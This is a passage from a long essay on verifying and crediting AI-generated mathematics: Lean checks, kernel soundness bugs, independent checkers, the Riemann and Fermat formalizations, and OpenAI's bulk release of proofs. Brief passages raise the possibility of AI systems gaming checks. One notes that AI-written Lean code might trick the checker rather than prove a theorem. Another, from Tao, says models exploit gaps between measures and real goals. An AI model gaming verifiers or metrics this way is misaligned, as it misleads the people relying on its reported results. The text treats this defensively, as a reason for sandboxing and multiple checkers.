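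Sometimes the Lean code does not attempt the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, Xena counts about 38, or 13%, whose code neither states nor proves that theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI said only that the code went with the paper, but a reader who sees the two side by side could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

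A Lean proof of the right statement does not show that the prose proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between finding some Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem and faithfully translating a whole text, including its arguments. A system that only has to produce code that compiles can replace a faulty step with a sound one, or prove the theorem a different way, and leave the error in the prose. Bastounis and colleagues show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the prose proof. The Lean proof still proves the theorem as stated in Lean, but readers of the manuscript can't treat it as a check of each written step.

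Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given computer program will ever stop. One can approach the halting problem by running the program for longer and longer, answering "no" until it stops and "yes" afterwards. The answer eventually becomes right and stays right, although there is no general way to tell when. For ambiguous prose, no fixed number of such limiting processes, nested inside one another, is enough. The result rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly, but a mathematician can still compare one theorem with its Lean version, which is all that the first of Buzzard's questions requires.

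### Does the code compile?

To compile a project, Lean runs its tactics, builds the proof objects and passes them to the kernel. An ordinary laptop can do this for a small project. Buzzard tried to compile the 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic had produced for Fermat's Last Theorem, but quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile there as Mathlib does.

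Buzzard also worked in a sandbox, an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Lean code can run arbitrary commands while it compiles, so a malicious file could delete the user's documents or tamper with the check. Hardware is another obstacle to independent checking, because few mathematicians have a machine of that size. Buzzard had to borrow one from the company whose work he was checking.

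### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean code can compile and still leave something unproved. A writer can put the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or declare a statement as a new axiom instead of proving it. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's editor marks a theorem as proved even if a lemma it depends on contains `sorry`. But Lean has a command that lists every axiom and any use of `sorry` that a theorem relies on, directly or through its lemmas. Proofs of ordinary mathematics use at most three axioms.

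| Axiom | What it allows a proof to assume |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Two statements that imply each other are equal |
| `Classical.choice` | One can pick an object of any type that has at least one |
| `Quot.sound` | When a relation is used to merge objects, related objects become equal |

Lean also lets programmers define their own notation, so a library could change what the symbols in a theorem mean without changing how the theorem looks on the screen. A tool called comparator addresses this. Someone writes a short "challenge" file that contains the intended statement, with `sorry` as its proof, and imports only trusted libraries. The settings shown on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, list this file, the file with the proposed solution, the theorems to compare and the axioms that the solution may use. Comparator then checks that the solution proves exactly the statements in the challenge.

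The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A system that only has to get past Lean might trick it if that is easier than proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) wrote in *Riemann con leche* in early December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit an error in Lean without being asked to. Treating AI code as untrusted is therefore a precaution, and it requires little beyond computing time.

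### Is the proof valid?

The kernel is a program written by people, and in the summer of 2026 AI helped people find errors in it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a July 22 release that fixed an error Patrick Hulin found using GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

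Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, but the kernel accepted it only because of an error in the kernel. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of `False`, a statement that Lean defines to have no proof. Any statement follows from a false one, so the faulty kernel could have accepted a proof of anything. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. De Moura calls the error a programming mistake, not a flaw in the logic the kernel implements. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then helped the developers search for other mistakes with a cybersecurity model, and they fixed all those he found.

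The usual protection is to check a proof with several programs written by different people, because the same mistake is unlikely to occur in all of them. The best-known independent checker for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated error for which a fix already existed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advises anyone who checks untrusted proofs to keep both Lean and nanoda up to date.

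Lawrence Paulson, known for his work on the proof assistant Isabelle, is harsher about storing proof objects for independent checking. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares it to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He prefers a design in which only the kernel can create theorems, so the program doesn't need to store a complete proof of each one.

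Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the errors found with Selsam's help. This largely answers Paulson's factual point, though the errors came from a deliberate search and not from a theorem someone claimed to have proved. Stored proofs have another advantage that matters more for AI. Once Lean has compiled the code in a sandbox, it can export the proof objects to a data file. Checkers elsewhere can then read that file without running the code that produced it, so malicious code has no opportunity to interfere with them.

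Independent checkers make it less likely that an error goes unnoticed. A checker that has been proved correct can rule out whole classes of error. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the nonprofit that develops it, began in late July with a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical.

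His next checker, con-leche, avoids this drawback because its proof covers the program as a whole. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and the objects of each type as members of that set. A statement is a type and its proof is an object of that type, so a proof of `False` would be a member of the empty set, which has no members. Con-leche can therefore never accept such a proof. It is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

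This guarantee assumes that the set theory in question is consistent. It also relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof, but an error in that kernel would matter only if con-leche's own proof happened to depend on it. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain errors. To guard against them, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

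In a longer-running project, lean4lean, Mario Carneiro is verifying a checker that follows the official kernel so closely that it shared the error behind the false disproof. De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the error when he reached that part of the verification, which is a good argument for doing it. Since October 2026, Lean has come with the checkers nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and users can run all four with one command.

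| What could go wrong | Protection | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The statement means something else | People read it and its definitions | The readers |
| The proof has a gap or an extra assumption | Lean lists the axioms used | The program that lists them |
| The code interferes with its own check | Compile in a sandbox, then check an exported copy | The sandbox and the export |
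| One checker has an error | Run several independent checkers | That they don't all have errors the proof relies on |
| Lean's logic has a flaw | Use a checker with a proof of correctness | The consistency of set theory |

### The four questions and the Riemann proof

The statement was the easiest part to check, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It differs from the usual wording in two details. It writes the excluded zeros as −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, which correctly makes the first one −2 because n starts at 0. It also excludes the point 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean still has to give it a value.

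Alpöge's code proves this statement and four others about Dirichlet L-functions. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two short files contain the whole claim, and the other 175,185 files only support it. A reader needs only those two files to know what the proof establishes. An odd definition in a supporting file could make the argument harder to follow, but it cannot change the meaning of a final statement written in Mathlib's terms.

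Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the most detailed set of checks on the day of the release. The table combines his results (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*) with those that the Lean and Mathlib communities reported the next day.

| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Experts vetted Mathlib's definition | Correct |
| Does the code compile? | Sutherland and dozens of others compiled 175,187 files | No errors |
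| Does it prove that statement? | List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| | Compare the theorems with a challenge file that imports only Mathlib | Two independent tools found a match |
| Is the proof valid? | Run every file through Lean's kernel again | Accepted |
| | Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| | Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
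| | Run lean4lean on every compiled file | Accepted |

Some of these checks ran into technical problems. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The released versions of con-leche and con-ron could not check the proof because they did not support one type of definition in it, so the successful con-leche run used a newer version. Sutherland records these as limitations of the tools, not as rejections of the proof. When he last updated the table, the official kernel was still checking the 62-gigabyte exported proof. By the next day, both the official kernel and con-ron had accepted it.

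Sutherland also confirmed that his copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. An altered copy could have given the words in the statement a different meaning.

Claude worked with Alpöge on the proof, wrote con-leche, and ran the checks for both Sutherland and Rubinstein through the coding tool Claude Code. The verdict does not depend on trusting Claude, however, because other people wrote nanoda and the official kernel, and Sutherland published the exported proof along with the commands for checking it. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test without using Claude.

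The shortened proof has since passed the same kinds of checks. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the 76,000-line edition on November 26, after a five-hour run. For the Riemann proof to be wrong now, all of these programs, including two that come with proofs of correctness, would have to contain errors that let both versions pass. That is far less likely than an undetected mistake in a long proof that only human referees have read.

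### From 20 work-years to 11 days

Such certificates used to be rare because people had to write the formal proofs. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that formalizing its proof took about 20 work-years. In August 2026, Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

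| | Kepler conjecture | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | People | Dozens of Claude agents |
| Time | About 20 work-years | 11 days |
| Length | About 500,000 lines | About 13 million lines |

Line counts exaggerate the difference in output because Claude's files repeat a lot of material. About a fifth of the lines in its proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Claude could also build on Mathlib and on earlier work toward the same theorem. The difference in time is more informative. Buzzard's five-year project, funded by a £1 million grant, aimed only to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known by the 1980s, whereas Claude proved the whole theorem.

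Most steps toward this result happened within a year. Hales dates the first to September 2025, when the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem with a system that needed human guidance whenever it got stuck. In January 2026, Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology produced in two weeks. Two months later, Math Inc. formalized the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000.

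The Fermat project also showed how much organization such work needs. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, agents in the early attempts lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating well. The attempt that worked used Prove2Me, a platform that displays theorems as a graph, linking each theorem to the ones needed to prove it. Agents used the graph to decide what to work on next. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line goal, but they sometimes set priorities, such as asking for a particular theorem "to be done soon".

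Before trying to prove a statement, agents usually checked that it was true, which caught several false statements early. These checks were fallible. On the last evening, another agent objected to a lemma that Claude had approved. Claude rechecked its argument, found that it had cancelled a map that cannot be cancelled, and posted a correction. A false lemma like this wastes effort but can't make the final theorem wrong, because Lean will not accept a proof of the lemma.

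Prove2Me's own checks were not enough to certify the theorem. The platform compiles each proof separately and assumes that the theorems it uses are true, so two false theorems whose proofs used each other could both pass. The team therefore rebuilt everything as a single Lean project, which doesn't allow circular arguments. They then checked the project with comparator and nanoda, and both confirmed it.

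Anthropic reports that the project used about six billion output tokens but doesn't give the cost in dollars. Each $10 that a provider charges per million output tokens would add $60,000 to the bill, before the cost of the text that the agents read. The agents produced about 460 output tokens per line of finished code, far more than a line contains, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, messages and failed attempts. Individuals can afford smaller projects. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to have Claude formalize, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

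The finished proof also has to be maintained. Moving it to a newer version of Lean changed about a quarter of its proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs. Large projects are also becoming a problem for checkers. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says current methods of running external checkers do not scale that far, so developers will need checkers that recheck only what has changed.

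### What a certificate leaves out

A kernel accepts 2 + 2 = 4 and Fermat's Last Theorem in the same way, so its acceptance doesn't indicate whether a result is important. Buzzard wrote that, mathematically, the Fermat formalization "tells us essentially nothing", because he was already 99.9% sure the proof was right. It did show how much of the literature a machine can now check. He hopes that such systems will flag incomplete arguments in his own field, where some papers rely on results "known to the experts". Checking one of those results could matter more than checking a famous theorem that nobody doubts.

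A certificate also does not record where the ideas came from. The Fermat proof follows the argument of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, as presented in a later exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. It includes 106 files adapted from two earlier Lean projects. One of these, by Best and colleagues, had already proved the theorem for a large class of exponents. Anthropic credits these sources, but Lean would have accepted the same code without the credits.

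A certificate does not explain a proof either, and the code behind it may not help. When Anthropic asked Claude to compare its Fermat proof with Buzzard's project, Claude called its own "not readable as mathematics". The agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, so the published code has no comments, and many of its lemmas have machine-generated names. This does little harm for Fermat's Last Theorem, because readers can learn why it is true from Wiles's paper or a later exposition. The Riemann proof has an equally good certificate, but its readers have only the code and unfinished guides.

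## How proofs are refereed, published and credited when models produce them in bulk

The Riemann proof had plenty of willing readers because it was one proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics. Six weeks earlier, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Few of those problems will ever draw a large audience, but somebody still has to work out whether the proofs are correct, what is new in them and who deserves credit.

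### The October release

The results came from an unreleased OpenAI model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave it about 4,000 problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

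In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. They report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems the model tried. The October release therefore gives some idea of how often the model succeeds, unlike OpenAI's ten August results. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which makes it harder to attribute the model's success to lucky searches for a single example.

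A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and spelling out assumptions. These 17 papers are about 2% of the 722 released, but that figure includes only mistakes found in the first few days, so it is not an error rate.

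The withdrawals show how errors spread when papers from the same batch build on one another. One of the most important manuscripts concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof that no such algorithm exists depends on two other new results in the release, and nobody had confirmed either by October 10. If each of the three papers has a 95% chance of containing no serious error of its own, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.95³, or about 86%.

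Outside checking has gone furthest where a computer can do it. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. For the others, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of the release, quotes a warning in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all the Lean proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. That check does not establish that each formal statement matches its paper, and Xena counted some that do not.

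Human readers have concentrated on the most famous results, such as the 199-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In the post *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven experts on formal proof wrote that the release contained "astonishing and important mathematics" but that most of the prose was impenetrable (Avigad, Buzzard et al., 2026).

Some mathematicians objected to the release itself. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group that opposes AI's encroachment on mathematics, said that posting more than 700 files at once was a display of power. It said mathematicians had not asked for this work and urged them to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao reposted the statement, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Mathematicians who advise OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

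### Five stages and a bottleneck

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a lecture Tao gave in July, describes what has to happen between the beginning and the completion. He starts with the simplest possible goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and revises it each time it falls short. Solutions can be false, so people have to verify them. A verified proof may be one nobody understands, so it also needs a clear explanation. Other mathematicians then have to accept the result, use it, and eventually work it into the standard theory of the subject. The table applies these stages to the October release.

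| Stage | What it involves | The October release |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Finding a proof | Results on 372 of about 4,000 problems |
| Verification | Establishing that the proof is correct | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| Exposition | Explaining it so that specialists can follow | Most of the prose is impenetrable, according to Avigad and colleagues |
| Publication | Editors and referees accept it on behalf of the community | OpenAI posted the papers itself |
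| Absorption | Finding the right general form and the best proof, and teaching it | OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences |

Tao calls the last stage canonicalization and considers it the slowest and most valuable. Models also learn mathematics from its results, because they train on theories that people have spent centuries reworking.

When only the first stage speeds up, proofs pile up in front of the others. This was already happening in August, when the online database of Erdős problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao thought many of them were likely correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it, and in several cases the submitters had said they were not qualified to do so.

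The supply of machine-written proofs will include ordinary specialist results as well as solutions to named problems, and anyone with a capable system can add to it. Weinreich describes a test in which the mathematician Ronnie Cheng wrote an ordinary specialist paper in combinatorics and, before releasing it, gave the project to an AI system called Danus. The system wrote a paper with an equivalent proof, although it had no access to Cheng's.

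A faster first stage can even reduce the number of good papers that get through. Suppose authors submit 100 papers a month, half of them worth publishing, and referees have time for 40. Now suppose submissions rise to 1,000, of which only 10% are worth publishing. If referees pick papers at random, they find fewer good ones than before:

| | Papers awaiting referees | Worth publishing | Refereed | Good papers found | Left over each month |
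|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Ten times as many submissions | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 4 | 960 |
| The same, with an automatic filter | 180 | 90 | 40 | 20 | 140 |

The filter in the last row rejects 90% of the weak papers and, by mistake, 10% of the good ones. Tao suggests that journals could use AI as such a filter, setting aside submissions with inadequate verification, missing credits or incoherent writing. In this example, the filter restores the number of good papers found, but 70 good papers a month still go unread because referees have no more time than before.

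In First Proof, 30 specialists spent two days refereeing 39 proofs. At that rate, refereeing the 722 manuscripts in the October release would take roughly 1,100 working days, or four and a half years of one person's work. The true figure is probably several times higher, because the First Proof problems all had human solutions of at most eight pages. Mathematicians could manage that once if enough of the right specialists agreed to help, but not if several companies each made such a release every month.

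AI-generated papers are also harder to referee than their length suggests. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) says that referees do not always check long papers line by line and rely partly on a proof's "smell". An experienced reader can often tell from the way an argument is set up whether its author knew what the difficulties were. This works because people who make deep mistakes tend to make superficial ones too. Models learn to produce text that looks like a correct proof, so an AI-generated paper can look flawless even if its argument is hopeless.

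Good writing can also hide the hard parts of a correct proof, and readers learn less when every step looks equally easy. Tao points out that people leave signs in their writing of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which help a reader see where to slow down. As a young man he worked through Jean Bourgain's notoriously hard-to-read papers and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

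### When the count becomes the target

Tao thinks the number of solved problems used to be a fair measure of progress in mathematics because mathematicians' various goals advanced together. Solving a hard problem usually required inventing a technique, which other people then learned, taught to students and wrote textbooks about. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

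Tao gives two reasons why AI makes this more likely. Models are trained to produce output that looks satisfactory, so they are unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. AI companies also have a financial interest in achievements they can announce. A company that wants a larger number of solved problems can give its model a longer list and choose problems that nobody has worked on seriously. It can do both without anyone developing or coming to understand a new technique.

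The October release contains 722 papers, 372 results or about 234 full solutions, depending on what one counts, but none of these numbers measures how many of the proofs contain an idea that people will use again. Leech and colleagues note, however, that the release includes solutions to problems of the highest theoretical interest, and other papers already build on the quasi-Riemann result. The number of later papers that use an idea would be a better measure than the number of problems solved, although such papers take years to accumulate and a company could inflate the number by having its model write them.

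### A talk as the test

Tao proposes as a rule of thumb that a result should not be published unless its authors can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit to earlier work. He would regard a proof that no person can explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has accepted it.

The rule shifts work from referees to authors. Generating a proof may cost a few hundred dollars, but preparing a talk on it can take an expert weeks, so no group could submit more papers than its members have time to understand. The rule is also harder to satisfy with polished text than a written requirement would be, because an audience can ask questions.

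If applied strictly, the rule would have stopped most of the October release. OpenAI would have needed specialists in geometry, logic, computer science and many other fields to study hundreds of papers before anyone outside saw them. This would have delayed useful work outside the company. Experts elsewhere could work through the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks because OpenAI had posted it, and others could start using results whose Lean proofs they had checked. The same objection to the rule applies in the case of the Riemann proof, which Alpöge could not fully explain when he released it.

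These objections are much weaker if "published" means accepted by a journal. Authors could post a proof with a clear warning about its status, and a journal would accept it only once somebody could explain it, whether or not that person had helped find it. Under this version of the rule, the October manuscripts would be available to everyone but would not yet count as finished contributions.

### The Leiden Declaration and the Navier–Stokes dispute

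The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics of June 2, 2026, is the closest thing mathematicians have to an agreed set of norms. It grew out of a September 2025 workshop in Leiden. In March 2026, the workshop's organizers warned in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) that AI-generated papers were adding to the load on a publication system "already strained to the breaking point". The declaration contains 23 recommendations to mathematicians, institutions and policymakers. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and thousands of mathematicians have signed it.

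Four of its recommendations to individuals apply directly to papers produced with AI. Authors should disclose the tools they used. They should make reviewing easier, for example by giving precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs. They should search for the sources of an AI system's ideas and say so if they cannot find them. Credit and responsibility should stay with people, not automated systems.

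The October release does fairly well on disclosure by industry standards. OpenAI said that a model had produced the results, how many problems it had tried, and how much computing an average result took. But Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. The release did less for reviewers. Many of the Lean proofs are useful, but Avigad and colleagues found that many differed from their prose versions in subtle or significant ways, so a reviewer can't rely on the Lean code without comparing the two. OpenAI promised better citations in future releases.

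Attribution was also a main issue in a dispute that had started a month earlier. On September 8, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down. OpenAI's answer is that they can, because some smooth flows "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. Avigad and colleagues write that the Lean proof seems to leave little doubt about the answer. Mathematicians were angry about how OpenAI had obtained the result, where its ideas came from and who deserved credit for them.

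Weinreich lists three responses from mathematicians within two weeks. On September 9, over 100 mathematicians founded the Association for Human Mathematics. Two days later, a group of Fields medalists published a statement about a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians, which about 8,000 people later endorsed. On September 21, nine leading mathematicians set up an advisory group to guide companies on such questions, and OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice for the October release.

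A Lean proof does not show where its ideas came from, so settling a dispute about credit requires a record of the work. In August, Tao complained that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the human help, the computing used and the overlap with earlier literature. Each of these affects how credit should be divided. If the prompt named the method, whoever wrote the prompt deserves part of the credit, and if the method was in a little-known paper, so does that paper's author. With its October release, OpenAI showed that a company can publish such a record, though it has done so for only ten of its results.

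OpenAI had also faced complaints about its August results. *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Scientific American, 2026) quotes the company's reply that it was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and would make small updates. Fournier-Facio, one of the critics, argued that a company doing high-level research should have to meet the same academic standards as everyone else. The two sides therefore agree on the standard but disagree about whether OpenAI meets it. Mathematicians who fail to cite a source can lose the respect of colleagues on whom their careers depend, and a company has less to fear from that.

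### Who is the author?

OpenAI openly disagrees with the declaration about authorship. It argued in August that putting human names on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of human intellectual work. Its staff accepted responsibility for the papers' correctness but not credit for the mathematics. Since then, OpenAI has signed its mathematical papers only "OpenAI".

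Gowers, who does not speak for the company, made a similar point in July. He wrote that the unit-distance proof used a good deal of human mathematics, but that the solution itself has not been credited to a person, "nor should it be in my view". Quanta Magazine, which quotes him, reports that Anthropic lists Claude as the author of its papers, while Google DeepMind still names its researchers and their academic coauthors.

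David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, told the magazine that the traditional idea of authorship combined many roles, and that a language model cannot fill all of them. The table lists the roles he mentioned separately and applies them to the October release.

| What a byline used to indicate | The October release |
|---|---|
| Who had the idea | The model, working from a prompt and the existing literature |
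| Who wrote the text | The model |
| Who takes responsibility for mistakes | OpenAI as a company |
| Who can answer questions about the work | The byline names nobody |
| Whose ability the work demonstrates | The model's |

The disagreement is smaller once these roles are separated. OpenAI is right that a human name in the traditional place would mislead readers about who had the idea, but the declaration is also right that somebody has to be responsible, and a company's name is a poor substitute for a person's. OpenAI did withdraw the three faulty papers within a day, as a responsible author should, but a specialist who is stuck on page 40 needs the name of a person to ask.

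The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, decided in 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility. In the same year arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post their papers before publication, told authors to report significant use of text-generating AI and not to list it as an author. It added that everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it, however they produced the text. These rules work well for a mathematician who uses a chatbot to tidy up a proof, but under them a paper in which no person had the idea or wrote the text has no honest byline.

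The rules also depend on authors telling the truth. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine, and the real share is probably much higher. Johannes Schmitt, who also helped write the declaration, has seen long technical manuscripts from people working outside their own fields that show the usual signs of bad AI writing but don't mention AI. Tao thinks it is essential to avoid a situation in which people use AI in secret because they fear criticism. Strict rules against AI-generated papers could lead to this, because they would punish authors who admit using AI to generate them.

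Limits on volume have a similar weakness. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for October 10 mentions a cap on preprints at arXiv. A cap protects a server from being flooded, but it doesn't help readers find the good papers or affect a company that posts its work on GitHub.

A new preprint server for mathematics, Hexagon, comes closer to solving the authorship problem. It requires a person to take responsibility for each paper, often under the words "Contributed by". That person must also state how much of the text AI wrote and how much of the paper they understand. This separates responsibility from credit and gives readers information that traditional bylines don't contain. Under Hexagon's rules, OpenAI could have posted all 722 manuscripts, but a named person would have had to sign each one and might often have had to admit understanding little of it. Specialists could then have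 seen which papers most needed their help.

Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, has a more radical proposal in case others use it anyway. Any mathematician who shows the understanding of a paper expected of its author could become a "co-owner", even years after it appeared. The October papers would begin with no owners, and readers could count a paper's owners to judge how well the community had absorbed the result. Journals would have to test every claim of ownership, and Weinreich accepts that explaining one paper in full can take a graduate course. The number of owners could also become a target, with people claiming easy papers and neglecting hard ones.

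Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect credit for discovery to lose its value altogether. In an essay that McBurnett summarizes, they compare mathematics to a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive who can make gold from anything. Gold then stops working as money, and fighting over it is pointless. They predict the end of an "ownership culture" in which the first person to prove a theorem has a lasting claim to fame, and they want recognition to go to exposition, teaching and synthesis. Etingof discloses that he has consulted for Anthropic since July, but says his views predate that work.

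### Registries and the rush to formalize

One way to manage many proofs is to keep a public registry of the formal ones. Tao lists Palomar, a registry of formalized proofs, among new projects that mathematics could use. A registry can record the exact formal statement proved and point to the code that proves it. For the October release, this would have made it obvious when the Lean code proved a corollary instead of a paper's main theorem. But more than half of the results had no complete Lean proof to register, and a registry entry doesn't explain the proof.

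Some enthusiasts want to go much further and formalize all of mathematics now, as a legacy for future generations. Avigad and colleagues share the goal but fear that haste would do lasting damage. They argue that for a theorem nobody doubts, a formal proof is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. When the company Math Inc. rushed out a formal proof of the sphere-packing results in early 2026, the team that had already been working on the 8-dimensional case tried to clean up the company's code, but found it easier to throw it away and write a better version, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues think the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem probably have little lasting value either.

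They also worry that a bad library could prevent a good one, because once somebody has formalized a subject, however poorly, few people will get funding or recognition for doing it again. They therefore consider a lousy formalization of existing results worse than none. Their argument is persuasive for established theorems, where the only thing to gain is code that people can build on. It is less certain that bad code would deter anyone, because the sphere-packing team carried on regardless, and Buzzard is continuing his work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

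Avigad and colleagues agree that the Lean proof of the newly generated Navier–Stokes result played a key role, because the prose alone would have convinced hardly anyone. Lean code for the October papers that still lack it would be worth having even if nobody ever read it. It could catch sign errors and show whether the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem still holds when the papers it depends on are included. Such code belongs in a registry or an archive, and people can carefully design a version for Mathlib later.

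### Can people still referee everything?

Referees could not check every line of every paper even before models wrote proofs. Editors already struggled to find a single referee for good papers, as Weinreich notes, and referees often relied on their general impression of an argument. Weinreich expects companies to offer machines as a solution to this problem too. Tao hopes that mathematicians will gain prestige from checking and digesting AI-generated proofs. Weinreich replies that checking large numbers of them sounds boring and asks how many anyone would agree to referee.

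Tao thinks journals still need human referees. Automatic tools can check proofs and filter submissions, but a result becomes part of mathematics only when other mathematicians accept and use it, which a tool cannot do for them. This is a good argument for keeping people involved in deciding what matters, but a weaker one for having them look for sign errors, which a proof assistant does better.

Another question is who pays for the experts' time. OpenAI has offered to fund workshops on major results produced by AI, which seems fair, since the company creates the extra work. Weinreich objects to a similar arrangement at First Proof, where some of the money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went to research grants for the referees who graded those companies' systems. The proofs were anonymous, so the referees could hardly have favored one company. They might still have been inclined to favor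 AI-generated proofs in general, and a fund that the companies do not control would remove that suspicion.

A striking example of refereeing by formalization involved a manuscript written by a human, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An ordinary journal might have taken years to referee it, but McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents formalized it in Lean within ten days of its announcement. They found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many such errors can be repaired, but the group also showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so the manuscript assumes what it sets out to prove. Any number theorist can now understand this objection in a minute, though finding it took an enormous amount of machine checking.

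## What mathematicians report about their own work

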